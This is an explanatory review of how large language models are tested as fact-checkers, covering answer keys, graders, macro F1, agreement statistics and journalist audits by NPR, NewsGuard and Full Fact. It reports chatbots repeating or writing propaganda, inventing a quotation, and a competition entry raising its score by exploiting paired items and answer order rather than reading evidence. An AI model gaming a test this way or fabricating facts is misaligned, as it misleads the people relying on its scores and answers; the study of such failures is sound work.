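# How well large language models check facts, and why the score depends on the grading method

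## What happens when a chatbot's fact-checking is tested?

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether a statement is true. Early systems split the work into stages, such as finding a statement worth checking, retrieving evidence and assigning a verdict. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, can do all of this in one reply. On the social network X, users ask Grok in public threads to settle disputed claims. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) cites this habit as a reason to test such models on real misinformation.

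In most tests, researchers choose claims, which are statements that can be true or false, and write an answer key listing the verdicts that count as correct. They then give the model each claim in a prompt. A grader, either a person or a program, decides whether each reply agrees with the key, and the model's score is the average of the grades.

Take the claim "The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon". The key is "false": the Moon is about 380,000 kilometres away, and an observer there would need eyesight some 17,000 times sharper than normal. Suppose someone puts the claim to a chatbot four times and gets these replies:

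1. "False."
2. "No, that isn't true."
3. "Some call this false, but the wall can be seen from the Moon."
4. "This is a myth."

A human reader can easily see that replies 1, 2 and 4 correctly reject the claim and that reply 3 wrongly endorses it. The true score is therefore three out of four, or 75%, and a good automatic grader should give the same score.

### Judging a claim, answering a question, writing a text

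Researchers use the word "factuality" for several tasks, and a score on one is a poor guide to another. One task is judging a claim that someone else has made. Another is answering a factual question with a name, date or number. A third is writing a text free of errors, which is a longer task because a single answer can contain many claims. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) split 170 answers from eleven mostly older models into individual claims and found an average of 11.3 per answer. About one in five of the claims that the evidence could settle were wrong.

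Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on the same facts as questions ("Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?") and as claims ("Is the following accurate? 'Bernardo Silva plays for Real Madrid CF.'"). All the facts, including Silva's club, had changed after the models' training ended. Without web search, GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, answered 23% of the questions correctly and judged about 55% of the claims correctly. The 55% is less impressive than the 23% because each fact supplied one up-to-date claim and one outdated one, so random guessing would have judged half the claims correctly but would rarely have named the right club.

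When models can search, neither the questions nor the claims are reliably easier. Google's Gemma 4 31B, working from a fixed set of search results, got 92% on the questions and 77% on the claims. Luna, with its own web search, got 93.5% on the questions and 97.5% on the claims.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gaps. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% on factual questions answered from memory, 73% on questions with a search tool, and 62% on long replies that had to stay faithful to a supplied document. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), another well-known test, has 1,000 short factual questions for the model to answer from memory. Scores on these tests don't measure fact-checking in the sense of the Great Wall example, though readers could easily assume they do.

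### Choosing claims and fixing the key

The easiest source of claims is a fact-checking organisation, because its claims already have verdicts. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses 24,611 claims from PolitiFact, an American site whose journalists rate statements on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Such a collection reflects what journalists thought worth checking. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025) also uses PolitiFact claims, but leaves out those that no public figure had made, mainly social-media posts, because PolitiFact had rated most of them false. This cut the set from 23,495 claims to 17,856 and changed the mix of verdicts that a model had to reproduce.

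Singh and colleagues instead used Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers attach to misleading posts on X. A language model turned posts and notes into 15,992 standalone claims. A claim counted as false if the note refuted it and true if the note supported it. When the team audited a sample of these labels, 90.3% matched an independent judgement of the facts. Some mismatches arose because the rewriting had changed a claim's meaning, for instance between "the highest" and "among the highest". Others concerned contested matters such as the status of Kashmir. A model that agreed with the auditors every time would therefore have scored only about 90% on that sample.

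Claims from chatbot answers have no existing verdict, so Niwa and colleagues paid three professional annotators to check each one, at about $7.50 per claim. The annotators chose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", using pages from a list of 1,397 approved web domains. If one annotator found supporting evidence and the other two found nothing either way, the answer key listed the claim as supported. This rule is sensible because one good source outweighs two failed searches, but it also lets one annotator's misreading determine the verdict.

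The answer key also needs a date. "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was true until Enrique Lores took over on 1 March 2026. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, so they recorded the date on which each verdict held. Claims need to be worded just as carefully. The Great Wall is visible from low orbit under very favourable conditions, so the correct verdict would be much less certain if the claim said "from space".

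### What the model can consult

A prompt can be a single line, as in the football example, or a page of instructions. Sahitaj and colleagues told the model to analyse the claim step by step, choose a verdict from a list and explain the choice. Their prompt also included the speaker and occasion of the claim.

The larger difference is what information the model has besides the claim. In the memory-only setting, which researchers call "closed book", it has only what it learned in training. In the evidence-supplied setting, the researcher puts a passage, a page or several pages into the prompt. In the web-search setting, the model writes its own queries and chooses among the results. Niwa and colleagues tested the same claims under several conditions, scoring the results by macro F1 (explained below), on which 1 is perfect. GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 from memory, 0.77 when given the deciding passage,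 and 0.70 when it had to find the relevant text among up to ten pages. The ten-page condition imitates search, but the researchers had already retrieved the pages.

Researchers have less control over what the model reads when it uses live search. When Walters and colleagues used Luna's own search tool, the model searched every time but opened a page in only 46% of cases. In the rest, it relied on the short snippets in the search results.

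Live search can also turn up the fact-check that the answer key came from. Sahitaj and colleagues guarded against this by excluding well-known fact-checking sites and any snippet with words such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk". In one of their conditions, DeVerna and colleagues deliberately supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles with PolitiFact's verdict attached. A high score in that condition shows that a model can pick out the right article and repeat its conclusion, which is useful in a product but is a different skill from working out the verdict.

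### Fixed labels and free text

Some tests require the model to give a fixed label, such as a last line reading "FINAL: ACCURATE", which a simple program can read. Others let the model write free text, which is what ordinary chatbot users see. The four Great Wall replies imitate this free text.

Fixed labels make grading easy, but models do not always keep to the format. DeVerna and colleagues received 1,035 malformed replies, 675 of them from one small Llama model. They had another model extract the intended verdicts, then checked 109 of these by hand and found no mistakes, so this problem is fixable. Requiring a label can also change the verdict itself, which is a harder problem. In a memory-only check, Walters and colleagues found that Luna's rate of endorsing false claims was 17.5 percentage points lower when it had to include an answer line than when it replied in free prose. If other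 models behave the same way, tests with fixed labels make chatbots look more careful than they are in conversation.

### Grading the reply

The strictest automatic method is exact match, which accepts a reply only if it is identical to the key apart from case or punctuation. Of the four Great Wall replies, only "False." would pass, so exact match is of little use for free text. Three other methods are more common there:

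- Substring matching accepts a reply if the key's text appears anywhere in it, as "false" does in replies 1 and 3.
- Semantic grading computes how close the reply and the key are in meaning and accepts the reply if the closeness passes a threshold, so that "This is a myth" could pass without sharing a word with the key.
- A judge model is a language model with instructions to decide whether the reply is correct, which means that it can take account of the "but" in reply 3.

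Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, has such graders built in. Its *Standard Scorers* documentation page lists exact, substring and model-based grading, each of which a researcher can select with one line of code.

Much of the research on how well these graders work concerns factual questions. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), Wang, Cheng and colleagues hand-graded five systems' answers to thousands of trivia and search-engine questions, then compared the automatic graders' results with the human grades. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) covers questions with short factual answers. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) and *CUS-QA* (2025) also use question answering.

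Wang and colleagues' findings may not carry over to verdicts. One question in the set they used asks where the greasers live in the novel *The Outsiders*, and the answer key is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". A reply that contains those words is very probably right, since it would have little other reason to mention Tulsa. The word "false" is far weaker evidence of a correct answer, because it appears in replies that reject a claim, in replies that report someone else's rejection, and in phrases like "not false".

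### From grades to a score

Accuracy is the number of correct replies divided by the number of graded replies. In the Great Wall example, it is 3/4, or 75%. The only difficulty is deciding which replies to include in the denominator. If reply 4 had been "I can't verify that", accuracy would be 2/4, or 50%, counting the abstention as an error, and 2/3, or 67%, excluding it.

Evaluations differ in which replies they leave out of the score. Walters and colleagues leave out abstentions, so one model's memory-only score rests on 194 claims and another's on 337. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* counts a reply in the wrong format as an error but drops a reply if the judge model's own output is unreadable. Neither rule is wrong, but a model that abstains on the hard claims will look better under Walters and colleagues' rule.

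Accuracy can also flatter a model when one verdict is more common than the others. The test claims in *CommunityFact* include 2,246 true ones and 1,332 false ones. A program that answered "true" every time would be right on 62.8% of them without checking anything. Macro F1 exposes this. For each verdict one computes precision (of the claims that the model labelled "true", the share that are true in the key) and recall (of the claims that are true in the key, the share that the model labelled "true"). F1 combines the two:

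F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The program that always answers "true" has a precision of 0.628 and a recall of 1 on "true", which gives an F1 of 0.771. Its F1 on "false" is 0 because it never gives that answer, so its macro F1 is 0.386. Singh and colleagues report that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had a macro F1 of 0.381 when it answered from memory without extended reasoning, slightly below the program's score.

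The name "macro F1" is used for two different formulas. The usual one is the average of the separate F1 scores for each class. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, point out that some researchers instead average precision and recall over the classes first and then combine the two averages. In one of their examples, a classifier that puts 10,000 of the 10,100 members of one class into the other scores 0.02 under the usual formula and 0.50 under the alternative. They recommend the usual formula.

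Accuracy and macro F1 both need a key. Often the question is instead whether two raters agree with each other, be they annotators, graders or models. Raw agreement is misleading here, because raters agree fairly often by luck. If two raters each call 95% of claims false, at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them. Chance-corrected agreement removes the lucky part:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

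A Cohen's kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through an example with 100 items, which can be restated as verdicts on claims. Two raters both say "true" for 20 claims and both say "false" for 50, so they agree on 70%. One rater said "true" 40 times and the other 30 times. If they had assigned verdicts at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54 of the claims. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which is much weaker agreement than 70% suggests.

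That version is Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi assumes that both raters say "true" at the same rate, here 35%, and comes to 0.34. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead of agreement, and works with any number of raters, even when some verdicts are missing.

Raters can agree closely and still be wrong because, as Artstein and Poesio note, two witnesses can share a prejudice. For example, two programs that both search the Great Wall replies for the word "false" will agree on all four, with a kappa of 1, and both will mark reply 3 correct.

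## How often do today's chatbots judge real-world claims correctly?

Human graders can judge free text without the shortcuts that programs need, which makes their tests a natural source of accuracy figures. In several tests that journalists and fact-checkers ran in 2026, public chatbots rejected most well-known falsehoods. They had more trouble with new pictures and videos that nobody had checked yet, and their answers to ordinary news questions often contained at least one mistake. Headline failure rates ranged from 7% to 90%, largely because the testers chose different questions and counted different things as failures.

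### Falsehoods already in circulation

In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR published a test it had run with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false stories in the news. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions, each about a false story that China, Iran or Russia had pushed between December 2025 and July 2026. For example, after Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. NPR put the questions to six chatbots, including Gemini and Meta AI, and to four search engines.

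All six chatbots rejected the premise about the monastery. Across the 30 questions, according to The Media Copilot's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026), they debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time and left it unchallenged in 12 of 180 replies, or 7%. Nearly a fifth of the replies fell in between. Someone praising the chatbots can therefore cite a failure rate of 7%, while a critic can count the in-between replies as failures too and cite about a quarter.

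The search engines failed on 18 of 120 result pages, or 15%. NPR counted a page as a failure only if its relevant links offered nothing but false information. A page with one accurate link among several false ones would pass, even though the reader would still have to pick the right link. The comparison with chatbots is therefore rough, but if anything it favours the search engines.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links below them, though they debunked most of the stories. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were usually correct, while Bing showed summaries for fewer than half, and most of those failed. DuckDuckGo did better than Bing but worse than Google.

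Google objected that many replies that NPR marked as failures still gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" rather than representative. The second objection seems fair. Few people ask questions like why Ukraine bombed a monastery, and the test measures resistance to propaganda more than everyday accuracy. A reply that rejects a false claim can also contain errors or rely on bad sources. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, but the claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. The Media Copilot also cites a finding by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis that the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews did not support about 11% of the overviews' factual claims.

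Chatbots did much worse in NewsGuard's own audits than in the test with NPR. The January edition of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers ten false claims and eleven chatbots: ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, Mistral's Le Chat, Perplexity, Pi and You.com's assistant. Together they repeated the false claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard ran the audit again in May with the same eleven products and ten false claims, and shares the results through a request form.

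Part of the gap between 7% and 28% probably comes from the prompts. NewsGuard's audits have tested each claim with neutral, leading and malicious prompts (Dataconomy, *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses*, 2025). For the monastery story, a neutral prompt might ask who was responsible for the damage, a leading prompt might ask why Ukraine did it, and a malicious prompt might ask for a news article that blames Ukraine. A chatbot that writes the article has done something harmful, but it hasn't necessarily misjudged the claim. A chatbot that rejected every falsehood when asked about it, but wrote propaganda whenever a user requested it, would get a failure rate of 33%.

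### When a chatbot declines to answer

A chatbot can also fail by giving no answer. In *AI False Claims Monitor*, Talbot and Olson (2025) sorted 330 replies from NewsGuard's June 2025 audit into false information, non-responses and debunks, and combined the first two into a "fail rate". Other NewsGuard headlines use only the share of replies that repeated the falsehood, and switching between the two measures can reverse the apparent trend.

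The clearest case is the audit of August 2025. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives the share of replies with false information as 35%, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of prompts that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as NewsGuard's summary in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) records. If every reply falls into one of the three categories, the share of debunks follows by subtraction:

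| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the falsehood | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the falsehood | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots spread nearly twice as many falsehoods but also debunked more of them. The combined fail rate fell from 49% to 35%. Among replies that gave an answer, the false share rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, a real increase but much less than a doubling.

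According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), AI companies had in the meantime changed their chatbots to answer more prompts instead of declining, and to search the web. Both changes made the chatbots more useful for some prompts and more likely to pass on misinformation for others. A single failure rate cannot show whether this trade-off was worthwhile, because that depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

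### Claims that nobody has checked yet

A chatbot with web search can often identify an old falsehood by finding an article that debunks it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, designed a trial that largely removes this help. From February 2026, its reporters put questions to five models just before publishing a fact-check on the same claim, then asked again afterwards. The reporters phrased each question neutrally, as an ordinary reader might, and judged the accuracy of the replies.

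In the first five months they identified 39 major errors, of which 33 came before publication and six after. Several models often made the same error, so the number of wrong replies is higher. Counting every model named in Full Fact's list gives 60 wrong replies before publication and seven after:

| Model | Wrong replies before the fact-check | Wrong replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 3 |
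| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

These counts can't be converted into error rates, because Full Fact does not say how many claims it put to each model, but Grok's total is still striking. No error on the list involves all five models, so a user who asked several of them would often have seen them disagree.

Of the 33 errors made before the fact-checks were published, 27 concerned pictures or video. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. Grok said a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed a fire in Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake when it dismissed genuine footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and it did so again after the fact-check was online.

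OpenAI replied that Full Fact had given the models links to social-media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that cannot open the picture has to rely on whatever text it can find about it. The trial is therefore better evidence of how the models handle pasted links than of how well they analyse images.

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used their developer interfaces, which differ from the apps that most people use. Google added that its models in the trial were out of date, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. Full Fact's list gives some support to the point about old models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three, has the fewest errors before publication. Google's retest is weaker evidence because the company ran it after Full Fact had contacted it, when the website could probably find published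 fact-checks.

The second round of questions shows that a published fact-check can help, but not reliably. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself, and some of the corrected replies on other claims cited Full Fact's articles. But two Gemini models still treated a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok at first invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact-check appeared, it dropped the quotation but denied that he was the mayor.

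Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found a similar pattern in a study summarised by The Media Copilot. Models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had, so they failed more than three times as often on unchecked narratives. Fact-checks may not account for the whole difference, since fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories that other outlets also cover. Full Fact's trial avoids this problem by comparing the same claim before and after a fact-check, although other coverage may have appeared in the meantime.

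When researchers take test claims from a fact-checker's archive, as DeVerna and colleagues did with PolitiFact, a high score is likely to overstate how well the model would handle a new rumour, because the archived claims all have published verdicts.

### Ordinary questions

Everyday questions produce a different kind of mistake. For the first report of its AI Trust Benchmark, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff graded the replies by hand on five criteria:

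- factuality, meaning accurate claims and no invented ones
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness, meaning current information
- consistency from day to day and from one wording to another
- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation.

The chatbots were reliably accurate on many questions, and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current. They also tended to give one answer for the whole United Kingdom where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. Prescription charges are one such difference. Patients in England usually pay and patients in the other three nations do not, so a plain "yes" or "no" would mislead some people. In a few cases the answers changed from one day to the next, and one model failed to give a coherent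 answer.

The consumer group Which? found similar problems when it asked chatbots about money. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT referred a user with a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. The chatbots also tended to give American information unless the question mentioned the UK. None of these errors involved a rumour that someone had spread. A chatbot that is good at spotting propaganda can still repeat outdated information from an old web page, and a test built from viral falsehoods will not detect that.

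Studies of news questions report the highest failure rates, partly because they grade more than accuracy. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found major accuracy problems in 20% of the replies. Gemini had a significant problem of some kind in 76% of its replies, more than double the rate of the others, largely because of poor sourcing, according to the report. The 76% is therefore not the share of Gemini's replies that were false.

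The same caution applies to Forum AI's test of chatbots on news and current affairs. The company, which evaluates chatbots, put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and collected 12,542 replies, which it describes as expert-judged. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so more than half failed without getting a fact wrong.

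Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that, across all topics, 9% of ChatGPT's replies contained a factual error, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. ChatGPT ranked lower in Which?'s *Can you trust AI*, a scored comparison on everyday questions, where Perplexity came first and ChatGPT finished ahead of only Meta AI.

Grok's 43% seems hard to reconcile with its score on a February 2026 test that used multiple-choice questions instead of free text. Each day for two weeks, Stanford researchers wrote questions based on that day's reports from six regional BBC News services and put them to six chatbots. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 got 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro got 93.7%. Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the services but only 79.3% for Hindi, so results from English-language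 tests may overstate accuracy for people who use other languages.

Grok's two figures are compatible because one is measured per question and the other per reply. Niwa and colleagues found about eleven claims in an average chatbot answer. If a chatbot gets each claim right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all eleven are right is 0.95 to the eleventh power, or about 57%. The other 43% of replies contain at least one error. The exact match with Grok's figures is a coincidence, since the questions differed and multiple choice is easier than free text. But in any long reply, even a small error rate per claim leads to a large chance of at least one error.

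### What a few dozen questions can show

Hand-grading is slow, so most tests with human graders use few questions. A few questions are enough to show that a chatbot can make a certain kind of mistake, as when Grok placed a Saudi fire in Tel Aviv. They can also reveal large differences, such as the one between Google's and Bing's summaries. But they are a poor basis for ranking chatbots with similar scores or for following a trend.

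Dataconomy reports that Mistral's chatbot repeated falsehoods 37% of the time in both the 2024 and 2025 audits, and describes this as consistent. Each audit gives a chatbot 30 prompts (ten claims in three prompt styles), so 37% means 11 prompts. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates that fit such a result, runs from about 22% to 54%. Mistral's chatbot could therefore have become much better or worse without the audits detecting it.

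Even that range is probably too narrow, because the 30 prompts cover only ten claims. A chatbot that accepts a false claim in one wording is more likely to accept it in another, so three prompts about one claim provide less information than prompts about three different claims. NewsGuard also takes its claims from current news, so the fall from 35% in August 2025 to 28% in January 2026 might mean that the chatbots improved or that the January falsehoods were easier to spot.

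The NPR comparison is somewhat firmer because the chatbots and the search engines faced the same questions, so an unusually hard set would have raised both failure rates. Assuming the replies are independent, the interval for the failure rate runs from about 4% to 11% for the chatbots and from about 10% to 23% for the search engines. This is decent evidence that the chatbots fail less often on these 30 stories. For any single chatbot, two failures in 30 would be compatible with an underlying rate anywhere between 2% and 21%.

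Full Fact asked each chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, collecting 1,540 replies from each. The repetition allowed it to find answers that changed overnight, but did not widen the range of questions tested. If a chatbot goes badly wrong on one civic question in a hundred, a random set of 22 has about an 80% chance of including no such question.

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, generated more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers from the government's website and tested eleven models on this material. It reported high variance and "long tails", meaning that the models occasionally gave unusually bad replies. Only a large set of questions is likely to reveal such replies. Putting 22,000 questions to eleven models would produce 242,000 replies, too many for a team of fact-checkers to read, so tests on this scale need an automatic grader.

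But a larger set does not make the questions more representative. The Stanford researchers and Forum AI each collected more than 12,000 replies within a few months of each other. Taken alone, the Stanford scores would make chatbots look nearly perfect at handling news, while Forum AI's election figure would make them look useless for it.

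## How much does accuracy depend on the evidence and the verdict scale?

The evidence in the prompt and the number of possible verdicts both make a large difference to a model's score. When verdicts are fixed labels, researchers can easily test factors such as these by giving the same model the same claims and changing one thing at a time. On one set of PolitiFact claims, GPT-4o's macro F1 was 0.26 from memory and 0.90 with retrieved summaries. On another set, a Llama model matched PolitiFact on about 40% of claims when choosing from five verdicts and 73% when choosing from two.

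### Six labels, from memory and with help

The first of these results comes from DeVerna and colleagues, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 PolitiFact claims made public between 2007 and 2024. The study appeared in the *Findings of ACL* in July 2026, but its models date from 2024 and early 2025. Each prompt named whoever had made the claim and defined PolitiFact's six labels, plus a seventh, "not enough information". These are the macro F1 scores for five of the models:

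| Model | From memory | With its own web search | With six retrieved summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| o1 | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |

The scores from memory are very low. GPT-4o chose PolitiFact's label for 27% of the claims, while a program that always answered "false" would have been right on 31%, because "false" is the most common label. (The program's macro F1 would be only 0.08.)

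Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did little better than standard models. Where reasoning helped, the average gain was 0.06, and Google's reasoning model scored 0.03 lower than the standard version. This is not very surprising, since many political claims depend on a particular figure or vote, and thinking for longer doesn't supply a fact the model never learned.

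Web search greatly improved the scores of OpenAI's models but did not help Google's. The search version of GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher than the standard version and included at least one link in 64% of its replies. Gemini 2.0 Flash with search included a link in only 14 of 6,137 replies, and its score fell. Products with web search can therefore differ greatly, so a result for one is weak evidence about another.

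### How much of the gain is copying?

The summaries gave the largest gains, but each one came with PolitiFact's verdict attached. DeVerna and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write them from PolitiFact's articles. For each claim, a search program then picked the three, six or nine summaries closest in meaning. The top six included the summary of PolitiFact's article on that claim 98% of the time.

The summaries included the verdict, so a model could score well without reasoning over the evidence at all. The experiment therefore can't establish the study's conclusion that models are held back by a lack of access to the right information and not by how they reason over it. A fairer test would remove the verdict from the summaries. Deleting the last line wouldn't be enough, because GPT-3.5 had seen the verdict when it wrote the text. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's own account for general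 readers, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, reports the average gain of 233% without mentioning the attached verdicts.

Not every model reliably copied the answer from its prompt. Llama 3.2 3B matched PolitiFact's verdict on only 41% of claims, even though the answer was almost always there.

Some of the gain from web search probably comes from copying too. When given no summaries, GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its replies. Sahitaj and colleagues tried to keep such articles out of their search results, and their gains were far smaller. Llama 3.3 70B's macro F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.35 on a five-label version of the scale. The comparison is loose because the models differ and because Sahitaj and colleagues supplied only short snippets from a single unrefined search, so better evidence might have helped more. Still,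 the gain was 0.04 without fact-checks and 0.50 with them, which suggests that much of the larger gain comes from published verdicts.

Models have improved since these tests, but there is less evidence on how much this changes the PolitiFact results. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) provides a partial update. GPT-5.4 scored 2,159 PolitiFact claims for how misleading they were, and the researchers used a cut-off to split the scores into two classes. The model correctly classified 91% of the false and mostly false claims and 66% of the true and mostly true ones, for a macro F1 of 0.725.

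This is a much easier test than choosing among six labels, and the set contained no half-true claims. It had 1,958 claims on the false side and only 201 on the true side. Those numbers imply that when GPT-5.4 placed a claim on the true side, it was right only about 42% of the time, so its verdict gave users little reassurance that a politician's statement was accurate.

### Evidence without a verdict attached

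Other tests supply evidence that doesn't state a verdict, so the model has to infer one. Its task is only to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, while most users want to know whether the claim is true. If a document repeats the Great Wall myth, the correct answer on such a test is "supported", even though the claim is false.

SciClaimEval, a 2026 competition, tests how well systems check scientific claims against the tables and figures behind them. Most claims appear twice, once with the original table or figure and once with a copy that the organisers altered to contradict the claim. The main measure is pair accuracy, the share of pairs for which the system labels the original "supported" and the altered copy "refuted". *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most successful entry, which combined several models. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 added, it reached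 a pair accuracy of 96.2% on the 352 pairs released for development.

The 96.2% score depends on knowing that the claims come in pairs. The system found the two copies of each claim by their identical wording, compared the models' confidence in each, and labelled the one with higher confidence "supported" and the other "refuted". The rules allowed this, and it raised the score of an earlier combination of models from about 73% to 93.5%. The team's scores of about 98% on the final blind test also relied on pairing. But someone checking one claim against one table has no altered copy to compare it with, so the scores for items judged separately are the better guide to ordinary use. When Claude Fable 5, the best single model, judged each item separately, it was right on 87% of tables and 85% of figures, and it got both members of a pair right 74.4% of the time.

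Bao and colleagues also found that the development file listed the supported member of each pair first, which revealed the answers. A system that broke ties by position would score 94.9% instead of 93.5% without reading the evidence any better. When Claude Opus 4.8 saw both versions side by side, it picked the right one 97% of the time when that version came first and 82% when it came second. The team's own software caused a larger error by using a hidden field that identified the pairs. This gave Claude Fable 5 a pair accuracy of 99.4%, which the team later corrected to 74.4%.

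The team attributes most of the remaining errors to alterations that nobody could detect from the image, such as two names swapped in a chart's legend. This seems too generous to the models, because the task is to compare the claim with the chart, which doesn't require detecting the alteration, and a swapped legend usually changes what the chart shows about the named methods. The system got 89% of the legend-swap pairs right. A few of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

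When the team added passages from the paper's text for claims that seemed to need context, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 84.3%. The passages described the original results, so they made the altered tables and figures look correct.

LLM-AggreFact is a larger test of the same kind for written text. It pairs each of 29,320 claims from eleven datasets with a document, and systems judge whether the document supports the claim. They are scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51% for a product their company sells, compared with 79.45% for the best system on the public leaderboard. The 95% interval for their score is 78.47% to 80.53%, so the two systems are tied.

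GauntletScore asks up to three commercial models about each part of a claim and combines their answers. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the whole system scored 80.0%, and the strictest model scored 79.6% on its own. Combining the models mainly changed the kind of error. The system accepted more supported claims than the strictest model did (82.5% against 79.7%) but caught fewer unsupported ones (77.5% against 79.5%). An editor who mainly wants to avoid publishing errors might prefer the single model, while one who has to investigate every false alarm might prefer the combination.

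Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of text, even with the relevant document in the prompt, and the average doesn't show this. Hobbs and Hinson report 91% on REVEAL, which contains steps from models' chains of reasoning, and 60% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions. The leading rivals also score about 60% on ExpertQA, where random guessing would get 50%.

### Where the errors arise

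An accuracy score doesn't show whether a fact-checking system failed because it never found the deciding passage or because it misused a passage it had found. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) follows the evidence through each stage of a system to see where it went wrong. The system searches a store of passages and gives a model at most eight of them, and the model chooses a verdict. A program then checks the verdict against the model's notes on the passages and changes it to "not enough information" if the two are inconsistent.

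The team ran 293 claims through the system. Of these, 193 came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, whose claims are based on Wikipedia, and 100 from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, gave the verdicts.

The researchers first made searching very easy by storing only the evidence that the datasets' annotators had selected. A single search returned all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system was still wrong on 62 of those 228 claims, and the model had all the evidence for 56 of the 62.

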